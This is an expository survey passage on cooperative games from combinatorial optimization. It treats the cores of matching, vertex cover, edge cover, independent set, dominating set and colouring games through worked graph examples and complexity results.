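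On the path, ab and cd each receive exactly 1. If a gets s and d gets t, then b gets 1 − s and c gets 1 − t, and the edge bc receives at least 1 exactly when s + t ≤ 1. So the core is a triangle with corners (0, 1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which correspond to the vertex covers {b, c}, {a, c} and {b, d}. The equal division is halfway between (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1).

Deng and colleagues reach the same description by treating bipartite matching as a flow problem. The usual construction adds a source with a link to every vertex of L and a sink with a link from every vertex of R. Each player owns the added link at their own vertex, and the original edges get nothing. Their 1997 report mistakenly lists bipartite matching as a game with "edge players", probably because the players are edges of the enlarged network, although they represent vertices of the original graph.

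### Who gets paid when teams earn different amounts

The edge–vertex matrix of a bipartite graph is totally unimodular, so the assignment game has a nonempty core whatever the teams earn. Vazirani (2022), in *New Characterizations of Core Imputations of Matching and b-Matching Games*, examines which players and teams do well in this game. One example is two copies of the path a–b–c–d in which ab earns 51, bc earns 100 and cd earns 50. In each copy, the best matching is {ab, cd}, which earns 101. Since b and c could earn 100 together, they must receive at least that much between them. This leaves at most 1 for a and d together, although both are needed to reach 101.

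In the core allocation (0, 51, 50, 0), players b and c together receive 101, more than they could earn as a team. This happens because each earns more with someone else. Vazirani proves that a team can be in this position exactly when no best matching uses it.

Shapley and Shubik showed that one core allocation is best for every player on one side, and another is best for every player on the other side. In the example, (1, 50, 50, 0) is best for a and c. Vazirani mistakenly gives (0, 51, 50, 0) as best for b and d. Under (0, 51, 49, 1), player d gets 1 instead of 0, b still gets 51, and every team still receives at least what it could earn.

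Having many good partners does not guarantee a large share. Suppose five players form a path whose edges are worth 1, 1.1, 1.1 and 1. The middle player belongs to both of the most valuable pairs, yet the only core allocation is (0, 1, 0.1, 1, 0). Each of the middle player's two possible partners could instead earn 1 with the end player next to them. Because one end player is always left over and would accept almost nothing, the middle player can keep only 0.1.

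Both end players get nothing because each is missing from some best matching. In an assignment game the converse also holds: a player who belongs to every best matching gets a positive share in at least one core allocation. The converse can fail on general graphs. Suppose pairs 1–2 and 1–3 earn 1.5 each, while pairs 2–3 and 1–4 earn 1 each. Player 4 belongs to the only best matching, {1–4, 2–3}, but gets nothing in the only core allocation, (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

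In all these examples, each pair in the best matching receives what it earns, so no money needs to pass between pairs. Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2022), in *The Complexity of Matching Games*, trace the general result to Eriksson and Karlander. If players form pairs, each pair divides its own earnings, and no two players could both do better by teaming up, then the matching is a best one and the shares are a core allocation. Every core allocation arises this way, on any graph.

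### Matching games on general graphs

Outside bipartite graphs, ν can be smaller than f, and the core is then empty. König's theorem still provides a way to compute f, using a doubled graph that has two copies v′ and v″ of every vertex v and two edges u′v″ and u″v′ for every edge uv. This graph is bipartite. Given a smallest vertex cover of it, each original vertex is paid 1/2 for each of its copies in the cover. The cover touches both copies of every original edge, so the endpoints of each original edge together receive at least 1. No payments with a smaller total can satisfy every edge, because placing them on both copies of each vertex would give a fractional cover of the doubled graph smaller than its smallest vertex cover, which is impossible in a bipartite graph.

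The method shows that payments of 0, 1/2 and 1 are always enough to reach f, and that f is half the size of a largest matching in the doubled graph. Doubling the triangle gives a ring of six vertices, whose largest matching has size 3, so f = 3/2. Benedek and colleagues describe a test by Biró and co-authors that uses the same doubling for weighted graphs and runs in time proportional to nm + n² log n for n players and m edges.

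Deng and colleagues describe all graphs whose matching game has a nonempty core. It must be possible to divide the vertices into two parts, A and B, either of which may be empty, such that:

1. the subgraph on A has a vertex cover W of the same size as its largest matching;
2. the subgraph on B has a perfect matching, which is a matching that includes every vertex;
3. every edge between A and B has its A end in W.

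If such a division exists, we can give 1 to each member of W, 1/2 to each member of B and 0 to everyone else. The two endpoints of every edge then receive at least 1 between them. The total is the size of W plus half the size of B, which equals the combined value of the matchings in the two parts.

Conversely, suppose the core is nonempty. Then ν = f, so some core allocation uses only the payments 0, 1/2 and 1. Let B be the players who get 1/2, A the others, and W the players who get 1. Every neighbour of a player who gets 0 gets 1. Hence W covers every edge inside A, and every edge between A and B has an endpoint in W. In a maximum matching, each pair receives exactly 1, and the matching includes every player with a positive share. It therefore pairs the members of B with one another and each member of W with a player who gets 0.

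A single edge can violate the condition on the edges between the parts. Suppose that players 1, 2 and 3 form a path with 2 in the middle, and that any two of players 4, 5, 6 and 7 can team up. If 2 can also team up with 4, paying 1 to player 2 and 1/2 to each of players 4 to 7 is a core allocation with a total of 3. If the extra edge instead joins 1 and 4, the core is empty, because giving weight 1 to edges 1–4 and 2–3 and weight 1/2 to each edge of the triangle 5–6–7 yields a fractional matching of value 7/2, while seven players can form at most three teams.

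The complete graph K₄, in which any two of four players can team up, has a perfect matching, so A can be empty. Its only core allocation gives each player 1/2. This is not an average of vertex covers, since every vertex cover has at least three members. If one player leaves, the other three form the triangle from the tennis club example, and the core becomes empty. In a bipartite graph, the core stays nonempty no matter who leaves.

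Weights can also give an odd group a core allocation. Suppose one pair in the triangle earns w, with w at least 1, and the other two pairs earn 1 each. The best pair earns w, and taking half of each edge gives (w + 2)/2, so the core is nonempty exactly when w ≥ 2. At w = 2, the strong pair get 1 each and the third player gets nothing, and any decrease in w empties the core. Vazirani gives a seven-player game in which a small change in the weight of one edge also determines whether the core is empty.

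### Vertex cover games

In the vertex cover game, an allocation of τ among the edges is in the core exactly when no share is negative and the shares of the edges at each vertex sum to at most 1. Deng and colleagues prove that the core is nonempty exactly when ν = τ.

If ν = τ, then f = τ because ν ≤ f ≤ τ, so the core is nonempty. Conversely, if the core is nonempty, the integrality theorem gives f = τ, and it remains to show that ν = f. Let W be a smallest vertex cover, and take a fractional matching of total f. The edges at each vertex have a total of at most 1, so the sum of these totals over W is at most |W|. This sum counts every edge at least once, because every edge has an end in W, and it counts edges with both ends in W twice. If such an edge had a positive value, f would be smaller than |W|. Since f = τ = |W|, only edges between W and the other vertices have positive values. These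 edges form a bipartite graph, which has a matching at least as large as any fractional one. Therefore ν = f = τ.

The argument also shows that the core, when nonempty, consists of the weighted averages of largest matchings. A core allocation is then a fractional matching of total τ on a bipartite graph, and by Birkhoff's theorem, every such fractional matching is a weighted average of whole matchings. The path a–b–c–d has only one largest matching, {ab, cd}, so its only core allocation is (1, 0, 1), as calculated earlier. A ring of four edges has two largest matchings, so its core consists of all allocations (s, 1 − s, s, 1 − s) with s between 0 and 1.

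Finding a smallest vertex cover is NP-hard, but one can decide quickly whether the core is nonempty, because this only requires checking whether the size τ of a smallest vertex cover equals the size ν of a largest matching. *Tractability of Konig Edge Deletion Problems* (2018) notes that a cover with only ν vertices contains exactly one end of each edge in a largest matching and no unmatched vertex. This restricts the search for such a cover enough to make it easy.

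1. Find a largest matching, which takes polynomial time.
2. Reject all unmatched vertices. Whenever a vertex is rejected, its neighbours must join the cover, and whenever a vertex joins, its partner in the matching must be rejected. Follow these consequences as far as they go.
3. If some matching edge is still undecided, try one of its ends and follow the consequences. If they lead to a contradiction, try the other end. If both ends fail, no cover of size ν exists.
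4. If one end works, keep that choice and go on to the next undecided edge. Nothing decided so far can conflict with later choices, so the procedure never has to go back.

In the triangle with matching {1–2}, vertex 3 is unmatched, which forces both 1 and 2 into the cover and gives a contradiction. In K₄ with matching {1–2, 3–4}, rejecting either 1 or 2 forces both 3 and 4 into the cover. Both cores are therefore empty. When the procedure fails, it shows that τ > ν but does not find τ. A smallest cover is therefore hard to find only on graphs with an empty core. When the core is nonempty, a largest matching gives both the total cost and a core allocation.

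Other ways of sharing the cost can fall outside the core even when the core is nonempty. On the path a–b–c–d, the Shapley value charges edges ab and cd 5/6 each and bc 1/3, so ab and bc together pay 7/6, although vertex b alone would cover both at a cost of 1. The Shapley value is always in the core of a concave cost game, one in which a player's extra cost never rises as the coalition grows. *On the Convexity of Independent Set Games* (2019) credits Okamoto with proving that a vertex cover game is concave exactly when the graph contains no triangle or four-vertex path. The path counts even if other edges join its vertices, so a four-vertex cycle is also excluded.

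### Edge cover games

The players in the edge cover game are the vertices. If every edge costs 1 and no vertex is isolated, an allocation w is in the core exactly when no share is negative, the shares of the two endpoints of each edge sum to at most 1, and all the shares sum to the size of a smallest edge cover.

By Gallai's theorem, a smallest edge cover has n − ν edges, where n is the number of vertices and ν is the size of a largest matching. A largest matching, plus one edge for each of the n − 2ν unmatched vertices, is an edge cover with ν + (n − 2ν) = n − ν edges. No cover is smaller, because a smallest edge cover consists of separate stars, each with one more vertex than it has edges. A smallest cover with k edges therefore has n − k stars. One edge from each star gives a matching, so n − k ≤ ν, or k ≥ n − ν.

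Deng and colleagues use this relation to show that w is in the edge cover core exactly when x = 1 − w is in the matching core, where each player's share xᵢ is 1 − wᵢ. The conditions correspond one by one:

- wᵤ + wᵥ ≤ 1 is the same inequality as xᵤ + xᵥ ≥ 1.
- If w has total n − ν, then x has total n − (n − ν) = ν, and conversely.
- If w is in the edge cover core, each player has a neighbour who pays at least 0, so no player pays more than 1 and no share in x is negative.
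- If x is in the matching core, no share exceeds 1, because each pair in a largest matching receives exactly 1 and unmatched players get 0. Hence no share in w is negative.

On the path, the corners of the edge cover core are therefore (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0). A player who receives 1 in a matching core allocation pays nothing in the corresponding edge cover allocation. If a graph has no isolated vertices, its edge cover core is nonempty exactly when its matching core is.

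The correspondence holds only when all edges have the same cost. When costs differ, the core condition becomes wᵤ + wᵥ ≤ the cost of uv, and subtracting from 1 no longer turns it into a matching condition. Lu and colleagues instead work directly with the linear program. On bipartite graphs it always has a whole-number optimal solution, so the core is nonempty for all costs. On any other graph, cost shares can cover at least 3/4 of the total cost without giving any coalition a reason to leave.

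### Independent set games

*On the Convexity of Independent Set Games* treats vertices as projects and edges as participants, each suited to the two projects their edge joins. A coalition can carry out a project only if it includes everyone suited to it, and each participant can work on only one project. On the path a–b–c–d, projects a and d need one participant each, while b and c need two each. At most two projects can go ahead, and these can be a and c, b and d, or a and d, which leaves participant bc idle.

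An allocation is in the core exactly when no share is negative, the total is the size of a largest independent set, and the edges at each vertex together receive at least 1. Deng and colleagues prove that the core is nonempty exactly when a largest independent set and a smallest edge cover have the same size. A set of vertices is independent exactly when the remaining vertices form a vertex cover, so a largest independent set has n − τ vertices. If no vertex is isolated, a smallest edge cover has n − ν edges, so the condition is again ν = τ and can be checked with the procedure for vertex cover games.

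The core of the independent set game consists of the weighted averages of smallest edge covers. On the path, {ab, cd} is both the only smallest edge cover and the only largest matching, so the core is again the single point (1, 0, 1). The cores of the two games differ on a star with three edges. In the vertex cover game, the center covers all the edges, and the three players can split its cost of 1 in any way. In the independent set game, they earn 3 from the three outer vertices, and the only core allocation gives each player 1.

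| Graph | Largest matching | Smallest vertex cover | Smallest edge cover | Largest independent set | Matching and edge cover cores | Vertex cover and independent set cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path a–b–c–d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | nonempty | nonempty |
| Star with three edges | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | nonempty | nonempty |
| K₄ | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | nonempty | empty |
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | empty | empty |
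| Ring of five | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | empty | empty |

### Choosing an allocation before the players change

An assignment game usually has many core allocations, and some are more robust than others to changes in the set of players. *Two-stage Stochastic Assignment Games* (Sanità and Verberk, 2025) studies a game in which the players first choose a core allocation. Then some may leave, others may join, and edges may appear or disappear, but everyone who stays remains on the same side of the bipartite graph. The players then need a core allocation for the new game. The aim is to choose a first allocation that minimizes the expected total loss of the players who stay, with the option of giving some players' losses more weight.

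Suppose that on the path a–b–c–d, player a will leave with probability 0.8 and otherwise player d will leave. If a leaves, the only core allocation of the remaining path gives c everything, and if d leaves, it gives b everything. If the initial allocation is (1, 0, 1, 0), the remaining players lose nothing when a leaves, but a and c lose 1 each when d leaves, so the expected total loss is 0.2 · 2 = 0.4. The expected total loss is 1.6 for the initial allocation (0, 1, 0, 1) and 1 for (0, 1, 1, 0).

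If the possible second stages are listed explicitly with their probabilities, a linear program of polynomial size solves the problem. Sanità and Verberk prove that every corner of its feasible region has integer coordinates. Some optimal plan therefore gives every player 0 or 1 in both stages, so each allocation is a minimum vertex cover.

If the probabilities are available only through random samples, no algorithm can solve the problem exactly in time polynomial in the input size and the number of samples, unless P = NP. The proof turns an arbitrary graph into a game in which one particular player must receive 1 in the first stage. The second stage depends on a random set of the graph's vertices. If the set is a vertex cover, the player's share must fall to 0, and otherwise it can stay at 1. The expected loss is the fraction of vertex sets that are covers, so computing it would count the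 graph's vertex covers, which is #P-hard.

An approximate answer is still within reach. The method is to draw N samples and find the best allocation for their average. If Λ is the sum of the weights on the players' losses and n is the number of players in the first stage, then

N = 2Λ² · ln(2ⁿ/δ)/ε²

samples are enough to come within ε of the smallest expected loss with probability at least 1 − δ. The 2ⁿ comes from the whole-number result: the proof needs to consider only allocations of zeros and ones, of which there are at most 2ⁿ.

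The same result settles a case of a problem outside game theory, the multistage vertex cover problem. A graph changes over time, and the task is to find a smallest cover at each stage with as few changes as possible between stages. Earlier work had shown that this is NP-hard even with two stages, when the first graph is a path and the second is a tree. Sanità and Verberk show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time, for any number of stages, if all the graphs are bipartite with the same two sides, so the difficulty in the hard cases comes from vertices that change sides between stages.

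## Dominating set games

In a dominating set game, a purchase at one vertex serves that vertex and all its neighbours, whereas each purchase in an edge cover game serves two players. Van Velzen introduced dominating set games in 2004 in *Dominating set games*, starting from a siting problem. The vertices of a graph are regions, and building a facility in region v has a nonnegative cost w(v). A facility serves every region at most k edges away. The problem is to find the cheapest set of sites that serves every region. When k = 1 and every facility costs 1, the solution is a smallest dominating set.

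### What a coalition may use

The siting problem determines the cost of the grand coalition. The cost of a smaller coalition also depends on whether it may use the land and roads of players outside it, so van Velzen defines three games.

- In the relaxed game, a coalition may build anywhere and use every edge of the graph.
- In the intermediate game, it may build only in its members' regions but may still use every edge.
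- In the rigid game, it may use only the subgraph that its members induce.

Libraries fit the intermediate game. A coalition builds them on its own territory, but readers can travel through other regions to reach them. Power stations fit the rigid game, because an outside region may refuse to let electricity cross its territory.

The example is a star with a centre and three leaves, where every site costs 1. The table gives the cost of the coalition of the three leaves.

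| Service distance | Relaxed | Intermediate | Rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| k = 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the relaxed game, the leaves build a facility at the centre. In the intermediate game with k = 2, they build it at one leaf, and the other two reach it through the centre. In the rigid game, each leaf needs its own facility whatever the value of k, because the leaves have no edges between them.

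For k = 1, the intermediate and rigid games coincide on every graph, because a region would use only a road that leads directly to a neighbour in the coalition. They can differ only when k ≥ 2.

### The core conditions

A coalition's cost never falls as the rules become stricter, and the grand coalition's cost is the same in all three games. The core of the relaxed game is therefore contained in the core of the intermediate game, which is contained in the core of the rigid game.

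The relaxed game is a covering game, with a row for each region and a column for each site. An allocation of c(N) is thus in its core exactly when no share is negative and, for each site v, the regions within k steps of v together pay at most w(v). By the integrality theorem, the core is nonempty exactly when the following program has an optimal solution in whole numbers:

minimize the sum of all w(v) · y(v)

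subject to: for each region, the y's of the sites within k steps add up to at least 1, and no y is negative.

The rigid game is not a covering game, and its core allocations can include negative shares. For k = 1, its core has a similar description in terms of stars. A star at v consists of v and any subset of its neighbours. An allocation of c(N) is in the rigid core exactly when, for every site v, each star at v pays at most w(v). The condition is necessary because the members of the star can build at v themselves. Conversely, given a coalition S and its cheapest set of sites, assigning each member without a facility to a neighbour that has one splits S into disjoint stars. Each star pays at most the cost of its centre, so S pays at most c(S).

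For every k, the relaxed core consists of exactly the rigid core allocations with no negative shares. The regions within k steps of v can build at v without outside help, since their shortest paths to v run through regions that are also within k steps. In the rigid core they therefore pay at most w(v) together, which is the relaxed condition.

The two cores can still be very different. On the star with k = 1, the total cost is 1. In the relaxed game, every nonnegative division of this cost is in the core. In the rigid game, each leaf can pay any amount between 0 and 1, and the centre pays 1 minus the leaves' total. At one extreme, each leaf pays 1 and the centre receives 2. No coalition objects, because any group of leaves without the centre would need one facility per leaf, and any group with the centre pays at most 1. This allocation is not in the relaxed core, because the three leaves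 could use the centre's site without the centre joining them and pay 1 instead of 3. With the three leaves' shares as coordinates, the rigid core is a cube, and the relaxed core is the corner of it where the shares total at most 1, which has a sixth of the cube's volume.

### One condition for all three games

Although the cores differ, van Velzen proved that, for every choice of costs and every k, either all three are nonempty or all three are empty. The other two cores contain the relaxed core, so they are nonempty whenever it is. The converse is less obvious because the rigid game allows negative shares, which might have made its core nonempty even when the relaxed core is empty.

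An example shows why they cannot. Regions a, b, c and d form a square, in that order, and a fifth region e is adjacent to a and b, like the roof of a house. Every site costs 1 and k = 1. No single site serves all five regions, so the total cost is 2. But a value of 1/2 on each of the sites a, b and c solves the linear program at a cost of 3/2, so the relaxed core is empty.

To rule out a rigid core allocation as well, we use the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which requires that the weights of the coalitions containing any given region add up to exactly 1. The stars around a, b and c are {a,b,d,e}, {a,b,c,e} and {b,c,d}. If each has weight 1/2, the weights add up to 1 for every region except b, which has 3/2. Removing b from the star around c reduces its total to 1 and leaves the coalitions {a,b,d,e}, {a,b,c,e} and {c,d}. Each can still serve itself from one site, so the weighted cost is 3/2,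 which is less than 2, and the rigid core is empty. Removing b from its own star instead would leave {a,c,e}, which needs two facilities because c has no neighbour in that coalition.

For k = 1, the same trimming works on every graph.

1. Take a fractional solution that costs less than c(N), and lower any y above 1 to 1. Every region still has enough service.
2. Let each region draw exactly 1 unit of service. It first draws y(u) from its own site u, then the rest from neighbouring sites, with at most y(v) from any site v.
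3. For each site v and each number t between 0 and y(v), form the star of v and the neighbours that draw at least t from it. The star shrinks a few times as t grows. Give each star a weight equal to the length of the range of t over which it occurs.
4. The stars that contain a given region now have a total weight of 1. A star at v costs at most w(v), so the weighted cost is at most the cost of the fractional solution. This is less than c(N), and the rigid core is empty.

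For larger k, trimming must not cut the path that connects a distant region to its facility. Trimming preserves this path if each region draws from the nearest sites first and all regions break ties in the same order. Suppose u draws from v, and u′ lies on a shortest path between them. Any site that comes before v for u′ also comes before v for u, so u′ draws at least as much from v as u does. Any trimmed group that contains u therefore contains the whole path.

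Fang and Kim (2005), in *A Note on Balancedness of Dominating Set Games*, derived the equivalence for two of the games differently, using a new 0–1 program for the domination problem and its Lagrange dual. Their abstract includes no result on how hard it is to decide whether the core is nonempty.

Chen and colleagues use the rigid game with k = 1 and do not allow negative shares. Disallowing negative shares excludes the payment of 2 to the centre of the star, but the equivalence implies that it never makes a nonempty core empty.

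### Rings

On a ring of n regions with k = 1 and unit costs, each facility serves three regions, so the minimum total cost is n/3 rounded up. Assigning 1/3 to every site satisfies the relaxation at a cost of n/3. No solution costs less, because summing the n constraints counts each site three times. The core is therefore nonempty exactly when 3 divides n.

In a ring of four regions, no allocation can satisfy the core conditions and cover the full cost. Under these conditions, any three consecutive regions pay at most 1 in total. There are four such groups, and each region belongs to three of them, so the four regions together can pay at most 4/3, which is less than the cost of the two facilities they need.

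If 3 divides n, the total is n/3, so the shares of any three consecutive regions must sum to exactly 1, and the shares repeat every three regions. On a ring of six, the core allocations are (s, t, u, s, t, u) with s + t + u = 1. No share can be negative, even in the rigid game, because two adjacent regions also form a star. Their shares therefore sum to at most 1, which leaves at least 0 for the third region. The rigid and relaxed cores are therefore the same.

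Extending the reach of facilities can make a core disappear and then bring it back, as on the ring of six:

| Service distance | Regions that one facility serves | Total cost | Value of the relaxation | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | nonempty |
| k = 2 | 5 | 2 | 6/5 | empty |
| k = 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | nonempty |

The grand coalition's cost stays the same when k increases from 1 to 2, because one facility still misses the region opposite it. But one facility can now serve any five regions, so those five together pay at most 1 and leave at least 1 for the sixth. The same argument applies to every region, so each of the six would have to pay at least 1, which is impossible because their total cost is only 2.

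### Trees and other graphs that always have a core

On a tree with unit costs and k = 1, a simple procedure finds both a cheapest set of sites and a core allocation. It starts by choosing any region as the root. Then, until every region has service, it repeatedly picks an unserved region as far from the root as possible, charges it 1, and builds at its parent, the next region on the way to the root. If the unserved region is the root, the procedure builds there.

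The procedure charges exactly what the sites cost, so it remains to show that no site could serve two charged regions. Suppose one could, and let u be the region charged first and u′ the other. They are at most two steps apart, and u′ is no farther from the root than u, so u′ is the parent, the grandparent or a sibling of u. The facility at u's parent serves all of these, so u′ already had service and the procedure would not have charged it. Each site can therefore serve at most one charged region, so the charges satisfy the core conditions. By weak duality, the charges also prove that no cheaper set of sites exists.

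On a row of seven regions with the first as the root, the procedure charges regions 7, 4 and 1, and builds at 6, 3 and 1. If a road joins the two ends into a ring, the total cost is still 3, but the regions can together pay at most 7/3 without giving any coalition a reason to leave.

Some graphs have a core allocation but none that charges every region 0 or 1. Suppose there are four towns and a hub for each of the six pairs of towns. Each hub is adjacent to its two towns and to all the other hubs. Two hubs can serve every region, and charging each town 1/2 is a core allocation. Charging two regions 1 each is not a core allocation, because every pair of regions has a site that serves both.

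When sites have different costs, the core depends on the neighbourhood matrix, which has a row and a column for each region and a 1 wherever the two regions are the same or adjacent. *Core Stability of Dominating Set Games* (Kong, Fang and Kim, 2008) studies graphs for which this matrix is balanced, in part to find out when the core is von Neumann–Morgenstern stable. A matrix of 0s and 1s is balanced if no square submatrix with an odd number of rows, at least three, has exactly two 1s in each row and column. (A balanced game is a different notion.) The smallest forbidden submatrix is the edge–vertex matrix of a triangle. Fulkerson, Hoffman and Oppenheim proved in 1974 that if a covering problem has a balanced matrix, its relaxation has a whole-number optimal solution whatever the costs. The core is therefore nonempty for all site costs when the neighbourhood matrix is balanced.

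This class includes trees and interval graphs, in which each vertex represents an interval on a line and edges join overlapping intervals. Both are strongly chordal. In a strongly chordal graph, every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, which is an edge outside the cycle that joins two of its vertices. Every cycle with an even number of vertices, at least six, also has a chord that divides it into two paths of odd length. All strongly chordal graphs have balanced neighbourhood matrices.

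Van Velzen also describes a class of graphs on which the games have nonempty cores for all costs and all k. Strongly chordal graphs have this property too. Joining all pairs of regions at most k steps apart in a strongly chordal graph produces another strongly chordal graph, and a facility with reach k in the old graph serves the same regions as a facility with reach 1 in the new graph. The minimum spanning forest game, a related location model, has no limit on the distance to a facility, and its core is also nonempty on trees.

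### Deciding whether a core allocation exists

Van Velzen conjectured that deciding whether a dominating set game has a nonempty core is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues proved this in 2025, even for k = 1 and unit costs. They reduced from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause of a formula.

1. For each variable x, draw a triangle with one vertex for "x is true", one for "x is false" and one dummy vertex.
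2. For each clause, draw a vertex and join it to the vertices of the three terms that would satisfy it.

The relaxation always has value n, where n is the number of variables. The weights in each variable's triangle must sum to at least 1 to dominate its dummy vertex, so every solution has total weight at least n. Assigning 1/2 to every "true" and "false" vertex gives a total of exactly n. This solution is feasible because the weights sum to 1 in each triangle and to 3/2 on the neighbors of each clause vertex.

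Because of the dummies, a dominating set of size n must contain exactly one vertex from each triangle and no clause vertices. Each clause vertex must then be adjacent to a chosen "true" or "false" vertex, so the choices satisfy the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a dominating set of size n. The core is therefore nonempty exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

A small example with two terms per clause works the same way. The clauses "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" are all true when x and y are true, so two sites serve the whole graph. Adding "not x or not y" makes the formula unsatisfiable. The graph then needs three sites, but the relaxation still has value 2, so the core is empty.

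In these graphs, a candidate for a core allocation is easy to find. No site can serve two dummies, so charging each dummy 1 satisfies every core condition except perhaps that the charges add up to the full cost. Deciding whether they do is hard, so the same graphs can be used to prove that core membership is NP-hard.

Core existence is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete. To prove that the core is nonempty, it is enough to give a set of sites and a nonnegative allocation of its total cost such that the regions any one site could serve together pay at most that site's price. These inequalities are quick to check, and they imply that the set is as cheap as possible and that the allocation is in the core. By contrast, in games whose coalition values are quick to compute, there is a short proof when the core is empty.

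In the vertex cover game, it is easy to decide whether the core is nonempty, even though finding a smallest cover is NP-hard. In the dominating set game, deciding whether the grand coalition can attain a lower bound on the total cost is NP-complete, even when the bound is obvious, as it is with the dummies. These results assume that each player owns one vertex, and the question is even harder when players own several.

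### Variants of the domination problem

In an integer domination game, a site can hold several units of service, and each region needs a given number of units across its own and neighbouring sites. *Balancedness of Integer Domination Games* (Kim and Fang, 2006) gives one condition under which both this game and its relaxed version have a nonempty core. Raising the requirement can make an empty core nonempty. On a ring of four regions, the core is empty when each region needs one unit. When each needs three, one unit at each site is enough, the total cost is 4, and charging each region 1 is a core allocation.

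If a coalition can buy any fraction of a facility, its cost is the value of the linear program. Kim and Fang (2006) show in *Balancedness and Concavity of Fractional Domination Games* that the core is then never empty. On the ring of four, the total cost falls to 4/3 and each region can pay 1/3.

In *On connected dominating set games*, Kim (2011) requires the chosen sites to form a connected subgraph, as in a wireless network where messages pass from relay to relay. Only connected coalitions can form. On a tree with at least three vertices, the cheapest solution is to build at every vertex except the leaves. Kim proves that the core is nonempty exactly when each of these inner vertices is adjacent to at least one leaf and its site cost is no more than the total site cost of its adjacent leaves.

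A row of five regions with unit costs fails this test, because the middle region has no leaf next to it. The total cost is 3. The first two regions together pay at most 1, as do the last two, and the middle region pays at most 1, so all three amounts must be exactly 1. But then the first three regions together pay 2, although they could serve themselves from the second region for 1.

However, the equivalence between rigid and relaxed games does not always hold. *The Cores of Paired-Domination Games* (Kim, 2015) studies villages that post guards in pairs, with partners in neighbouring villages. In one example, five villages lie in a row, and a guard costs 1 in the middle village and 2 in each of the others. The cheapest solution posts guards in villages 2, 3, 4 and 5, at a cost of 7. In the rigid game, the allocation (4, 0, −1, 0, 4) is in the core. In the relaxed game, the pair in villages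 2 and 3 can serve the first four villages for 3, so the fifth village must pay at least 4. By symmetry, the first must also pay at least 4. No share in the relaxed core can be negative, so the shares would total at least 8. This exceeds the cost of 7, so the relaxed core is empty.

The pairs 2–3 and 3–4 together serve every village and cost 3 each, for a total of 6. Trimming fails here because village 3 belongs to both pairs, and each pair needs its guard there. In ordinary domination, a region is the centre of only its own star, so it can always be removed from any others.

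## Colouring games and stability within every coalition

*Submodularity of some classes of the combinatorial optimization games* (Okamoto, 2003) illustrates the colouring game with a mobile phone company whose transmitters need frequency bands. Transmitters with overlapping areas need different bands. If each band costs 1, a coalition pays the chromatic number of its induced subgraph, the smallest number of colours the subgraph needs.

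### The core of a colouring game

By the rule for covering games, an allocation is in the core exactly when no charge is negative, the charges total χ, the chromatic number of the whole graph, and the charges within any independent set total at most 1.

Suppose the graph is bipartite, with sides L and R and at least one edge, so that χ = 2. Each side is an independent set and pays at most 1, so each must pay exactly 1 for the total to be 2. Charging 1 to each end of a single edge and nothing to the other vertices is a core allocation, because no independent set contains both ends. Deng and colleagues prove that the core consists of the weighted averages of these allocations.

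This follows from treating the charges in L as a supply, the charges in R as a demand, and the edges as transport routes. For any set A of vertices in L, A and the vertices of R with no neighbour in A together form an independent set, which pays at most 1. Since R pays exactly 1, the neighbours of A pay at least as much as A does. By the flow version of Hall's theorem, the whole supply can then be sent along the edges to meet the demand, and the amount sent along each edge is its weight in the average. On the path a–b–c–d, the corners of the core are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

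A cycle of five vertices needs three colours. Its largest independent sets are the five pairs of non-adjacent vertices, and each vertex belongs to two of them. In a core allocation each pair pays at most 1, so adding the five conditions shows that the players pay at most 5/2 in total. They must pay 3, so the core is empty. The relaxation also has value 5/2, which it attains by giving each pair weight 1/2.

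An independent set contains at most one member of a clique, so if the largest clique has χ members, charging each of them 1 is a core allocation. But a core allocation can exist even if every clique is smaller. Suppose eight transmitters stand in a ring, and each can share a band only with its two neighbours and the transmitter opposite. No three can share one band, so the eight need four bands. Any four transmitters include two that can share, so the largest clique has only three members. Yet charging each transmitter 1/2 is a core allocation.

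It is also the only one. The ring splits into four neighbouring pairs in two ways, so every such pair pays exactly 1 and the charges alternate between s and 1 − s. Opposite transmitters pay the same amount and together pay at most 1, so s and 1 − s are both at most 1/2, and every charge must therefore be 1/2. Deng and colleagues show more generally that such examples arise when the number of vertices equals χ times the size of the largest independent set.

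Two constructions show why core membership is hard on general graphs.

1. Add a separate triangle to any graph, and charge each of its three vertices 1. This allocation is in the core exactly when the total cost is 3, which means that three colours are enough for the original graph. Deciding this is NP-complete.
2. Take a graph F with n vertices and a number k of at least 2. Give each vertex k − 1 companions, each of which conflicts with everyone outside its own group. Each group can share one colour and companions from different groups conflict, so the cost is n. Charging each of the nk players 1/k is in the core exactly when F has no independent set with more than k members.

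Deng and colleagues call both core questions NP-complete. The membership question cannot literally be NP-complete unless NP = coNP, because the second construction shows that it is coNP-hard.

### When every coalition has a core allocation

If some players never join, the others need a core allocation of their own. In a totally balanced game, every coalition has one. Colouring games are totally balanced if and only if the graph is perfect, and the proof is short.

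In a perfect graph, every coalition's cost equals the size of its largest clique, so charging each member of that clique 1 and everyone else 0 gives a core allocation for the coalition.

If the graph is not perfect, some coalitions need more colours than their largest clique has members. Let H be a smallest such coalition. For any player in H, the other members need only as many colours as their largest clique has members, which is at least one fewer than H needs. In a core allocation for H, those other members together pay at most their own cost, so the player must pay at least 1. But H is not a clique, so it has two members who do not conflict. They would pay at least 2 together, although one colour is enough for them, so H has no core allocation. In the ring of five, for example, removing any vertex leaves a path that needs two colours, so each of the five players would have to pay at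 least 1 towards a total of 3.

Core membership is also easy to check on perfect graphs because, as Vazirani notes, polynomial-time algorithms can find the independent set with the largest total charge. The core consists of the weighted averages of the largest cliques, as in bipartite graphs, where the largest cliques are edges.

*Totally balanced combinatorial optimization games* (Deng, Ibaraki, Nagamochi and colleagues, 2000) also covers matching and vertex cover games. Both are totally balanced exactly when the graph is bipartite. König's theorem provides a core allocation for every coalition in a bipartite graph. Every non-bipartite graph contains a cycle with an odd number of edges.

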